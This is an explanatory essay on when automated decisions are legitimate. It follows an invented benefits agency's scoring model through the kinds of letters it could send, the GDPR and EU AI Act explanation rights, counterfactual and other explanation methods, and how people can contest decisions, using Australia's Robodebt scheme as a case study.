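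Beliefs about legitimacy can also be mistaken on a larger scale. Stone and Mittelstadt mention Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect more such mistakes about automated systems because people stop questioning institutions they deal with every day, software seems objective, and companies keep its workings secret.

People's beliefs about legitimacy still matter. If claimants think the agency has no right to decide their claims, they may stop cooperating, and the scheme could fail however good its scores are. Public disapproval can also force an institution to change, as campaigns against sweatshops put pressure on Nike and Apple. David Beetham, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside Weber's, holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from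 their believing it to be legitimate. If most claimants think that nobody should lose her income without first being asked about it, an agency that never asks has a problem by their own standards, even if it does well in opinion polls.

Polls are particularly weak when errors are rare. If the agency surveyed all 10,000 claimants and everyone whose payments had continued was content, it could report 98% approval. The ten people whose payments it had wrongly stopped would make up 0.1% of the answers, and the agency could not use the survey to tell them apart from the 190 overclaimers.

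## Reasons owed to the person affected

The empty sentence about regulations made readers more content with the student's rejection, but the student could not have used it. To give her something more useful, an authority can *explain* the decision by telling her how it came about, or *justify* it by telling her why it was acceptable to decide that way.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, connect explanation and justification with two kinds of reason that philosophers distinguish. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, and a *normative* reason counts in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John gives blood because he wants to know whether he has a disease and the donation service will test him for it. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk. Software's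 decisions can also be explained without being justified. Babic and colleagues imagine a procedure for allocating donated organs that is simple and fair, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Patients could understand this procedure completely and still have good reason to object.

### Three letters to one claimant

Consider again the carer whose undeclared deposits were loan repayments from her sister. Suppose the agency's current model relies on two facts about her, the deposits and a recent change of address. It gives her a score of 0.95, and the agency stops her payment. The agency could send her any of these letters (the statute is as imaginary as the agency):

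- *The score letter.* "We have stopped your payment. Our system put the probability that your claim is an overclaim at 0.95, and we stop payments automatically above 0.9."
- *The factor letter.* "We have stopped your payment. The factors that raised your score were regular deposits that you did not declare (0.70) and a change of address in the past year (0.15)."
- *The findings letter.* "We have stopped your payment because section 12 of the Benefits Act excludes anyone with undeclared income above £200 a month. We found that you received £350 a month in March, April and May, and we treated it as income. Our evidence is your bank statements, which we enclose. Section 30 allows us to make this decision by computer, and the head of payments is responsible for it."

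With the score letter, she can check that 0.95 is more than 0.9. If the agency has published its weights, she can dispute them. But she can't dispute anything about her own claim, because all she learns about it is its score. The agency could send the same letter to all 200 people, changing only the name and the score.

The factor letter shows her that the agency noticed the deposits, and it would let her correct a wrongly recorded address. She could also lower her score next time by asking her sister to pay in cash, though that wouldn't change whether she is entitled to the money. She still doesn't know why moving house should count against anyone, or whether the law allows the agency to count it.

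The two figures are also easy to misread. They come from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a score among the facts behind it. It credits each fact with the average amount it adds when the facts are entered in different orders. Suppose the model gives 0.10 with neither fact, 0.70 with the deposits alone, 0.15 with the move alone and 0.95 with both. The deposits add 0.60 if they come first and 0.80 if they come second, an average of 0.70. The move adds 0.05 or 0.25, an average of 0.15. Together with the starting figure of 0.10, these make 0.95. Without the move, the carer's score would have been 0.70 and a caseworker would have read her file, but she would naturally conclude from the 0.15 that the move hardly mattered.

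Babic and colleagues are equally critical of LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one person's case. A simple formula can match the model closely near one case but not everywhere, so the next claimant gets a different formula. They regard the result as a rationalisation of the model's output. That seems a little harsh, since the carer could use a formula that is accurate near her case to work out what a small change in her data would do. But the formula gives her no reason to think the agency should have stopped her payment.

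The findings letter lets her check whether the money arrived, whether it was income, and whether the Act allows the agency to decide this way. She can answer that loan repayments are not income and enclose her sister's letter. An adviser who has never seen the software could help her. Stating the facts found can also expose absurd mistakes. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessment for a state-provided caregiver in which the assessor recorded no foot problems for someone because the person was an amputee. Anyone who received that finding in a letter would have spotted the mistake immediately.

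The agency can't write a findings letter from a score alone. If the software flagged a claimant because she shops at night and pays her rent in two instalments, the agency has found no undeclared income to report in the letter. It would have to check her file for some before stopping her payment, and by the agency's own weights, reading all 200 files costs twice as much as it saves. Software could complete some of the letters at little cost, such as by adding up deposits. For the rest, anyone who thinks the agency owes claimants a findings letter needs a reason that those weights don't include.

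Even the findings letter doesn't include a justification for the rule it applies. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people need a justification of the whole system as well as of their own result. Their sample sheet for jobseekers, based on a planned Austrian system for rating employability, lists points for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm them. An agency could publish one such sheet for everybody. Kolářová and Schmude add that institutions should be mainly responsible for checking whether a system is legitimate, since individual complaints cannot fix a systemic fault.

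### Arguments for giving reasons

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal theorist Frederick Schauer points out that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If an official writes that she stopped the carer's payment because regular transfers from relatives count as income, her reason covers every claimant whose relatives regularly send money. She thereby commits herself to deciding those cases the same way unless she can point to a relevant difference. A duty to give reasons therefore pushes officials to treat like cases alike, because an official who expects people to hold her to such commitments will think harder before she writes and find it more difficult to favour a friend.

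The agency's threshold is a general commitment, and software keeps to it more strictly than any official would, but it covers only scores. A promise to stop every claim scored above 0.9 doesn't commit the agency to treating money from relatives in any particular way. If the agency retrains the model next month, it could treat the same deposits differently without breaking that promise.

Schauer's argument also implies that giving reasons burdens officials. An official who gives a reason commits herself about cases she hasn't seen, and she may be wrong about them. The official who wrote about transfers from relatives, for example, probably didn't mean to include birthday presents. But the commitment helps the carer, who can point out that the stated reason is too broad.

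Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, is concerned with what citizens need in order to authorise power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who govern others must exercise power in the right way and with authorisation from those they govern.
2. Authorisation resembles consent, so it has little force if people can't find out what they have authorised or whether officials are keeping to it.
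3. People can find this out only if officials can explain how they reach decisions and who gave them the power to do so.
4. So those who govern must be able to explain their decisions.

To support the second premise, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. Lazar thinks the constable has no authority over you, because nobody can establish it. One might instead say the constable has authority but can't prove it. Either way, you have no good reason to obey this constable rather than an impostor. A claimant is in much the same position if the agency doesn't tell her which law allows it to stop her payment.

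An explanation can reveal that a decision rests on an unlawful rule, as Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows. An automated system sent people thousands of demands to repay benefits, and Lazar reports that it applied an income-averaging rule that the authorities had no right to apply. Averaging is especially unfair to seasonal workers. Someone who earns £12,000 in six months and claims benefits for the other six appears to have earned £1,000 in every month, including those in which she truthfully declared no income. A model could predict the results of this rule with 99% accuracy, but its confidence would not reveal that the rule was unlawful.

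Lazar also thinks people need protection from decisions that are right only by accident, on the premise that fair procedures should protect people from the risk of a bad decision, not only from bad decisions that occur. Suppose the agency stops a woman's payment because of her postcode, and she turns out to have an undeclared job. She was overclaiming, but the agency had found no evidence of this and would have treated an honest neighbour the same way. Some of the agency's 190 correct stops may be like this, but all 190 count as successes in its error rate.

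Lazar also asks whether a slight change in the data, or a different model of equal quality, would have reversed the decision. Being right 95% of the time shows that the method isn't right by accident across the 200 claims as a group, but it doesn't show whether the decision on any one claim would have changed.

These arguments support a letter to the carer less directly than they seem to. Lazar holds that officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, not just to the people they decide about. The agency could often satisfy this duty by explaining its system to the public or to Parliament, as long as it could also explain a particular decision when someone asked. Lazar suggests that a person often has no valid complaint of her own if the decision about her was correct. The decision about the carer was wrong, so she does have a complaint, but nobody knows that when the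 agency sends the letter.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) comes closer to a duty owed to the carer herself. It starts from people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to put their case to decision-makers and adjust their behaviour to the rules. Vredenburgh thinks this interest is especially important in institutions that are hierarchical and that people do not freely join, which describes a benefits agency well. Vredenburgh argues that opacity seriously threatens this interest, and that explanations are necessary to protect it and impose a tolerable burden. People therefore have a right to an explanation of both the rules behind a decision and how those rules led to it.

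The carer's case shows both sides of this interest. If she had known that regular transfers counted as income, she could have told the agency about the loan in advance. Once the payment has stopped, she needs to know that the deposits were the problem before she can explain them. The score letter does not include either piece of information.

The premise about the burden of explaining decisions is probably the most open to dispute. *No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, denies that people have a right to an explanation in most cases, even of a specific bureaucratic decision. A duty to explain that is manageable for an agency with 200 stopped payments might be much heavier for a lender that refuses a million applications. The lender's applicants can also usually apply elsewhere, unless every lender uses the same model.

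### Doing without reasons

A judge may believe she refused bail because of the defendant's record when in fact his manner had irritated her. People often invent reasons after the fact without realising it. If courts accept the judge's written reasons, it seems to be a double standard to insist on knowing how software really works. Babic and colleagues point out that an appeal court usually reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and doesn't try to discover what moved her. Evidence of a bribe would be an exception.

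The chapter on legitimacy quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions require people to give reasons because human minds are inscrutable and prone to bias. Institutions don't expect these reasons to be an accurate report of anyone's thinking. Lazar similarly says that an official can explain a decision by stating the procedure, evidence and authority behind it, without examining her private motives. Software, or the institution that uses it, could explain decisions in the same way.

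This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but it awkwardly implies that the agency's reasons needn't describe what went on in the model, just as the judge's needn't describe what went on in her head. The agency could stop the carer's payment because of her score and then tell a clerk to search her file for a lawful ground, and the findings letter would look the same. The letter is a pretence if the agency would have stopped the payment whatever the clerk found. But if it would have kept paying her had the clerk found no undeclared income, the reasons in the letter control the decision, even though the score prompted the search.

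Another objection is that people can reasonably trust what they don't understand. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which doctors have recommended for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Patients trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines. Babic and colleagues argue that people can likewise trust a system that is reliable and ethically justified, even if nobody can explain how it works.

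Lazar replies that the medical case has three features that are often missing elsewhere: researchers can test whether a treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors want what their patients want. When a judge detains a defendant because software predicts that he will be arrested again, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. The benefits agency can test its predictions by investigating a batch of claims to find out which were overclaims. But its interests are less aligned with those of claimants, since it saves money whenever it stops a payment, rightly or wrongly.

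Lazar also thinks justifying the result is not enough, because that doesn't show how officials reached the decision or whether they had the right to make it. A wise dictator, for example, might give excellent reasons for every decree without having the right to issue any of them.

This disagreement is smaller than it looks. Babic and colleagues defend a right to a justification in place of a right to an explanation, and they think it is strongest for sensitive decisions about scarce resources. In their example, a kidney patient called Tom asks why he is so low in the queue. They would tell him which considerations bear on who should get a kidney, such as medical need and the chance of a successful transplant, and assure him that his race played no part. For less serious decisions, they suggest that people might have to apply for a justification. They would presumably accept most of the findings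 letter, and Lazar would mainly add the sentences about who made the decision and under what law.

The objection about accuracy is harder to dismiss. The most reliable way to make a model's reasoning clear is to use a simple model, but for data such as scans or long medical records, one that performs equally well may be hard to find or may not exist. Suppose a points formula that any clerk could explain led to 14 wrong stops, compared with an opaque model's ten. If reasons were merely a courtesy, it would be wrong to take money from four more entitled people to provide reasons. But reasons can also shorten mistakes. Count a wrong stop as 5 if it lasts six weeks and 1 if it lasts three days, as before. If the formula's clear reasons enabled six of the 14 people to get their money back in three days, its wrong stops would total 46 (8 × 5 + 6 × 1). The opaque model's ten would total 50 if all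 of them lasted six weeks.

How much accuracy a decision-maker loses by giving explicit reasons depends largely on whether the law has already settled the criteria. A benefits agency can use an opaque model to choose which claims to check and then decide them by a rule that everyone can read, so it may lose little accuracy. An employer may not know beforehand what makes an applicant promising. If she commits herself to criteria that applicants can verify, she may overlook people whom a less explicit method would have found. An experienced interviewer who can't say what she is looking for may also miss such people if she has to use explicit criteria, so the problem is not limited to automated decisions.

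A prediction given without reasons can make decisions less accurate, because someone who doesn't know what it is based on can't combine it properly with other evidence. Suppose a caseworker reads a claim scored 0.75, which means odds of 3 to 1 that it is an overclaim. She finds regular undeclared deposits, which are four times as common among overclaimers as among entitled claimants. If the deposits are unrelated to anything the model used, they raise the odds to 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92, and by the agency's weights she should stop the payment. If the model already took them into account, the odds are still 3 to 1 and she should keep paying, because 0.75 is below 0.833, the threshold for stopping payment when no further review is available. She can't tell which calculation is correct without knowing the reasons behind the score.

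The court in *State v. Loomis* allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and noted that other, independent factors supported Loomis's sentence. But COMPAS draws on matters such as drug use, age and difficulty finding work. A judge who sees only the final score and also considers the defendant's drug use may be counting it twice.

This argument doesn't require a full account of the model. A list of the facts the model used would greatly help the caseworker, even though the factor letter was a poor justification for the carer. The argument is weaker for the automatic stops, where nobody combines the score with anything else.

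### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, broadly those that have serious effects and that no human being takes. (The section on human escalation deals with Article 22, which defines these decisions.)

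The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in 2025. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the firm had arrived at her score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not enable her to understand the score. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing more. Another court then asked the CJEU what the law required.

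An expert whom that court consulted thought the firm should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted it to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the information.

In February 2025, the CJEU held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision. According to Data Protection Report, a law blog, the ruling entitles her to learn the procedure and principles that the firm applied to her data. The firm does not have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not count as an intelligible explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that the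 information contains trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

If the invented agency were in the EU, the score letter would almost certainly fail this test. CK's firm had given her a score and a remark about weighting, and the Austrian court found even that insufficient. Adding the threshold would show the carer why a score of 0.95 stopped her payment, but not how the agency had used her data to produce the score. The factor letter could probably pass if the agency explained it in plain words and added that a caseworker would have read her file if she had not moved house. The findings letter is the best justification of the three, but it might fail as it stands because it omits how the software used her data. To both justify its decision and comply with Article 15, the agency would need to add that information.

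Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, creates a separate right that covers decisions based on the output of most of the "high-risk" systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The listed systems include those for deciding who gets public benefits and for assessing credit. A person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one plainly extends to decisions that a caseworker makes on the basis of a score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

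The score letter would meet part of this demand, because it states quite clearly that the system's role is to stop the payment when the score is above 0.9. But a probability is hardly the main element of a decision about whether somebody had undeclared income, so a statement of confidence alone would probably fall short here too. The findings letter would do much better under Article 86 than under Article 15, though it would still need a sentence about the score's role.

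It is not entirely clear when people can start relying on Article 86. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so its formal date is still 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. An agency could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. A claimant could answer that Annex III already lists the agency's system and that the legislators chose not to postpone her right. Until a court settles the point, she would be safer relying on the GDPR.

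## Contestability and the evidence it needs

*Contestability* is a decision subject's real power to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. Schmude et al. (2025) distinguish it from explainability, which is meant to help people understand a system. A claimant can find the mistake in an agency's explanation and still get nothing if nobody has to act on it.

Abiri thinks people need a credible second look at a decision. They must be able to challenge it easily before an impartial reviewer, and the remedy must be able to correct the rule behind the decision as well as the result. A right to complain alone falls well short of contestability, since an agency could answer every complaint without changing anything.

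Contesting a decision also differs from *recourse*, which means changing something about oneself to get a better result next time. A bank that tells a rejected applicant to pay off her credit card is offering her recourse. In giving this advice, the bank assumes it was right to reject her, whereas an applicant who contests the decision claims it was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the two require different information. Advice is useful only if it concerns something she can change, such as her savings, but a challenge may depend on something she can't, such as her age or race.

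### Wrong about the fact, or about the data

Freiesleben and colleagues describe what a successful challenge must show. They judge a decision by the decision-maker's own standards, because most disputes never reach a court and an institution that stands by its principles should accept an argument based on them. The agency's principle is to stop overclaims and pay everyone else. It also accepts a certain risk of error, since it stops payments automatically above 0.9.

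A decision is *normatively* incorrect if it is wrong about the fact, such as when the agency stops a payment to someone who was entitled to it. "Normatively" refers to the agency's own norm, whether or not that norm is good. A decision is *epistemically* incorrect if it differs from what the person's data warrant, given the accepted risk. Let x be the true facts about a claimant that the model is meant to use, and p(x) the true share of overclaims among people with those facts. Her data warrant an automatic stop if p(x) > 0.9. But the agency has only the model's estimate, p̂, and the facts in its file, x̃, and either may be wrong. It stops her payment if p̂(x̃) > 0.9.

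Either kind of error can occur without the other. If the model's estimates and the files are accurate, the data warranted all ten of the agency's wrong stops, although the agency was wrong about the fact each time. A clerical error might also lead it to stop the payment of someone who really was overclaiming. That stop would be correct about the fact, even though her data didn't warrant it.

### What common explanations reveal

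Many researchers hope that people can use explanations of a model to find its mistakes. A person compares the explanation with her own sense of how such decisions should be made, and a conflict between the two suggests that the model is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three kinds of explanation and argue that, even if her intuition is right, the conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere near her case.

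A *counterfactual explanation* names a change that would have reversed the decision. In an example they computed from German credit records, a model rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. It is hard to see why borrowing slightly more should help. If the two applications deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them, but it may have been right to reject the real application and wrong about the imaginary one. So the applicant has found a fault in the model without showing that she should get the loan. (The model was a poor one, chosen for illustration. It was right about 68% of its test cases, when approving everybody would have been right about 70%.)

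The simple formula that LIME fits around one case can show that the model counts a fact in the wrong direction. Suppose a claimant learns that declaring more of her earnings would have raised her score. If honest declarations should lower it, some of the model's estimates near her case are inaccurate. But an estimate can be inaccurate without changing the decision. If the model's estimate is 0.97 and the true figure is 0.93, the data still warrant the stop.

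*Anchors* are sets of conditions that almost always lead the model to the same decision in cases like the claimant's. An anchor might be "undeclared deposits and a recent move". If the claimant knows a sound rule that forbids automatic stops for some people who meet those conditions, the model must be treating some of them wrongly. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, however, the rule doesn't cover the claimant, and the model is right about her. If a sound rule did cover her, she could rely on that rule and wouldn't need the anchor.

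Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so evidence of a nearby error is a reason to look further but not to reverse the decision.

### A payment entered twice and an unseen contract

Suppose a claimant earned £600 in March and declared it, but her employer's payment appears twice in the agency's data, so she seems to have hidden £600. The model gives her a score of 0.95. When the agency removes the duplicate and runs the model again, her score falls to 0.08.

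Her argument relies on the model, so she doesn't need to criticise it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the model is right about what data warrant, and she can show that her true data lead to a different decision, then the original decision was epistemically incorrect. The agency could avoid that conclusion only by doubting its own model. If the corrected score were 0.70, she could demand that a caseworker read her file, but not that the agency simply restore the money. If it were 0.93, the automatic stop would stand despite the mistake in her file.

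To make this argument, she has to see the data the agency used and learn what the model would have output with the correct figures. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend *what-if access*, which lets people test the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

Another claimant, also scored 0.95, has a file with no mistakes. It records an undeclared payment of £3,000 from a company in March. She has a contract showing that she earned the money before her claim began, and under the imaginary Benefits Act such money doesn't count. The model has no field for contracts, so no correction to its inputs would help her. Her contract is *overruling evidence*, meaning facts outside the model's inputs that would change the decision if the agency considered them.

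The agency's weights determine how strong this evidence has to be. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the claim is an overclaim. When a caseworker has the contract and no further review is available, she should stop the payment only if the probability of an overclaim is above 0.833, or odds of 5 to 1. Evidence 3.8 times as likely to come from an entitled claimant as from an overclaimer brings the odds down to that level (19 ÷ 3.8 = 5). If it were 100 times as likely, the probability of an overclaim would fall to about 0.16.

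In practice, the agency has no records of how often overclaimers produce contracts like the claimant's, so she has to persuade the caseworker that her contract matters.

Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence with a theorem that decisions based on more evidence will on average contain no more mistakes, provided that the probabilities are the best possible ones. This is true if both errors count equally, but it can fail for the agency, which counts wrongly stopping a claim as five times as bad as paying an overclaim. Suppose it has no caseworkers and 100 claims, each with a 0.84 probability of being an overclaim. It stops them all, 16 of them wrongly. New evidence then splits them into 50 at 0.88 and 50 at 0.80. The agency stops the first 50, six wrongly, and pays the other 50, of which 40 are overclaims. It now makes 46 mistakes instead of 16, but the weighted loss, which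 it aims to minimise, falls from 80 (16 × 5) to 70 (6 × 5 + 40), and ten more entitled people keep their money.

They also treat disagreement among equally good models as grounds for a challenge. But a claimant may have been overclaiming even if some of those models would have left her payment unchanged. The disagreement therefore seems a good reason for a caseworker to read her file, but not to restore her payment without doing so.

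The GDPR gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions and express their point of view. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it may already entitle them to all these kinds of evidence. But the regulation gives little detail on what contesting a decision involves, so a court could read it more narrowly.

### Enough for a review

Huang and Grote require less evidence for a challenge. They count a decision as contestable if the person can get enough evidence to trigger a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision. Explanations are more useful by that standard, because a nearby error might justify a review.

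They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. If a better test result would have got him an interview, he could use that counterfactual to challenge the rejection, but he would also have to show that his illness lowered the result and had little bearing on the work. If changing only an applicant's race would have got her an interview, that alone may be enough for a challenge. She doesn't have to prove that she was the best candidate, because her complaint is about what the employer's model relied on.

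However, a decision usually has many true counterfactuals, and an employer can choose to disclose a harmless one. A model might still have rejected a black woman if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but have accepted her if she had been a white man. Checking two traits takes three counterfactuals, and checking five takes 31, even if each trait has only one alternative. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test their own hypotheses on the model, with a caseworker to help them choose. The number of questions has to be limited, because outsiders with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information.

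Errors in the data need a simpler remedy. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts. A counterfactual about her debts would reveal the error, but she might just as easily receive one about her savings. The bank could show her its record and ask whether it is correct.

Henin and Le Métayer put more of the burden on the institution. *Record Sufficiency* reports their argument that explanations are not enough to make algorithmic decisions legitimate and that the decisions must be justifiable and contestable. They designed Algocate, a tool that produces evidence for and against a decision by reference to norms. Under such a procedure, the claimant with the contract could cite the rule about money earned before a claim, and the agency would have to answer with a rule of its own rather than the claimant's score of 0.95.

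Freiesleben and colleagues object that the tool needs a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. Few lenders could provide either. A benefits agency can start from a statute, but even statutes contain words such as "reasonable" that nobody can reduce to logic. A tribunal can still demand a justification without the tool, by asking the agency which rule it applied.

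### Challenging the threshold or the rule

A claimant who thinks that 0.9 is too low may have no corrected data or overruling evidence to offer. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can challenge a decision-maker's principles, as when a student argues that using AI in an exam shouldn't count as cheating. People can also challenge the accepted risk by arguing, for instance, that a school's threshold produces too many false accusations. Their framework leaves out both kinds of challenge. This is a serious omission for the ten, since the data in their files warranted the stops and some of them may have no further documents to show.

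Different bodies would have to hear different parts of such a challenge. A tribunal that hears benefit appeals can decide whether one claimant was entitled to her money, but it usually has no power to change the agency's weights. A court can decide whether the law allows the agency to stop payments based on a score. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* examines how common-law courts could adapt their review to such cases. But a court is unlikely to decide that a wrong stop should count as 12 instead of 5. That argument belongs before the legislature or officials who answer to it.

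People could also make it before the system is in use. Alfrink et al. want systems to be open to human intervention during design and development, not just after a decision. *Transparency as design publicity* recommends that institutions declare their design choices so that the public can debate and revise them. Claimants' groups could then dispute the 5 before anyone lost a payment. This would suit people who can't appeal effectively alone, though someone would still have to organise them.

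### Records for a challenge

A claimant can't dispute a rule or a piece of data that nobody recorded. *Record Sufficiency* proposes that a reader with only the record of a decision and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it may be relied on for, work it out again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. The record must also be true, and the institution should make it at the time of the decision so that a reader can tell the original grounds from a later rationalisation. American administrative law has a similar rule. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that an agency may elaborate on the reasons it originally gave but may not add new ones.

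For each automatic stop, the invented agency would need to keep:

- the data it used, with the source of each item
- the score, and a working copy of the version of the model that produced it
- the threshold and weights in force
- the legal rule, with the agency's findings and its evidence for them
- the official responsible, and the time at which the agency made the record
- the way to challenge the decision

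The working copy matters to the claimant whose payment appears twice. If the agency retrains its model each month and deletes the old one, she can't find out what score she would have received with the correct figure from the model in use when the agency stopped her payment. The new model might give her 0.92 for unrelated reasons.

A standard form doesn't guarantee a useful record. In one test in *Record Sufficiency*, an automatic format check accepted a record that left the rule and the route of challenge blank. The paper also reports that 18 of 25 explanations online platforms had given for restricting content or accounts had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and the author checked coding done by a language model. Even a complete record can be false. In a survey the paper cites, some practitioners described colleagues falsifying records. A reviewer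 therefore needs some evidence from a source other than the agency, such as the employer's payroll.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme let people submit better evidence but still failed badly. It began in 2015 and looked for benefits overpaid since 2010. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what she had declared. LSJ reports that if the figures differed, she received a letter asking her to disprove the claim or pay the debt.

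Suppose someone earned A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the whole year would suggest that she had failed to report A$600 in each of the 13 fortnights when she received benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), she would seem to owe A$250 for each of those fortnights, or A$3,250 in all, even though she owed nothing.

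The tax office's annual figure was correct, so she couldn't win by correcting it. She needed payslips to show when she had earned the money. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the payslips were "overruling evidence", and the scheme allowed people to submit it.

This evidence was hard to get. According to an extract from the official inquiry's report, published by the lobby group Self-Employed Australia, compliance officers had previously examined each file and used their legal powers to get information from employers, whereas under Robodebt people had to contradict the income figure themselves or face a debt, possibly with a 10% penalty. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that this often meant finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department could have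 compelled others to produce them.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. In 2020 it had agreed to cancel or refund the debts, and the settlement added A$112 million in compensation.

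Individual appeals did little to stop the scheme. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, yet the department kept using it. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt and leave the method in place for everyone else. The department did not stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019, the month the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts, the scheme had faced heavy public criticism for about three years.

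A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, reported in July 2023. It found that the department's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, quotes the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making. Such a body could examine a rule without waiting for someone to appeal.

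Robodebt's decisions were arguably never really contestable, because people who can't get the evidence have little more than a right to complain. Contestability therefore depends partly on who has to look for the evidence. Huang and Grote observe that someone who contests a decision has to find the error herself, whereas the institution is responsible for showing that its model is reliable. An agency that acts on weak evidence and waits for objections transfers its own work to people who are much less able to do it.

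### The limits of appeals

Even a fair appeals system costs money. By the invented agency's weights, reading all 200 files before stopping payments would cost 100 and save only 50. Reviewing only appeals can be more worthwhile because claimants often know whether they were entitled. Suppose the ten claimants whose payments were wrongly stopped appeal, along with 40 overclaimers who hope to win anyway. Reviewing these 50 files costs 25. If the caseworker makes no mistakes and restores the ten payments within three days instead of six weeks, each wrong stop counts as 1 instead of 5, which saves 40. Appeals stay worthwhile as long as there are fewer than 80 in total.

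Freiesleben and colleagues also acknowledge that what-if access could expose trade secrets and that considering extra evidence could be burdensome. They reply that if an institution can't support challenges, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision. That demand is reasonable for an agency that can take away somebody's income but harsh for a small lender.

Dishonest claimants may also exploit the system. With what-if access, an overclaimer might learn that two deposits of £175 look less suspicious than one of £350. Limiting the number of queries would help. Contesting a decision is also harder to exploit than recourse, because a claimant has to prove what happened, not just find an input that gives a better score. She could forge a contract, but a caseworker could telephone the company to check it.

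Unequal access is harder to deal with. Claimants with time, education or a good adviser are more likely to appeal, and those with savings can better afford to wait for the result. Suppose both of the wrongly stopped claimants with regular earnings appeal successfully, but only four of the eight irregular earners do. Appeals then reduce the uncorrected wrong stops from ten to four, and all four fall on irregular earners. Free advice and simple forms could narrow the gap. The agency could also look for the same mistake in other files whenever an appeal succeeds. If one employer's payroll data contain a duplicate payment, for example, its other employees may have lost money too.

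*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* describes people's challenges as "fire alarms", without which a system gets too little feedback to correct itself. But a lack of challenges doesn't show that the decisions are right. If six appeals succeed, the agency might report that 3% of its 200 stops were mistaken, when the true figure is 5%. Six successful appeals could also come from a batch with 60 wrong stops, if only one in ten of the people affected appealed. Some people don't know they can appeal, some assume the computer must be right, and some pay a debt they don't owe because they are frightened.

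To find out, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of its stops, whether or not anyone had appealed. If it fully investigated 60 of the 200, it could expect to find three of the ten wrong ones, and would have less than a 3% chance of finding none. Even if each investigation cost only as much as an ordinary review, the sample would cost 30 and prevent losses of at most 15. An agency that applied its weights to each file separately would therefore never take the sample, and would keep relying on an appeal rate that can't be used to tell how often it is wrong.

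## Human escalation and what a human adds

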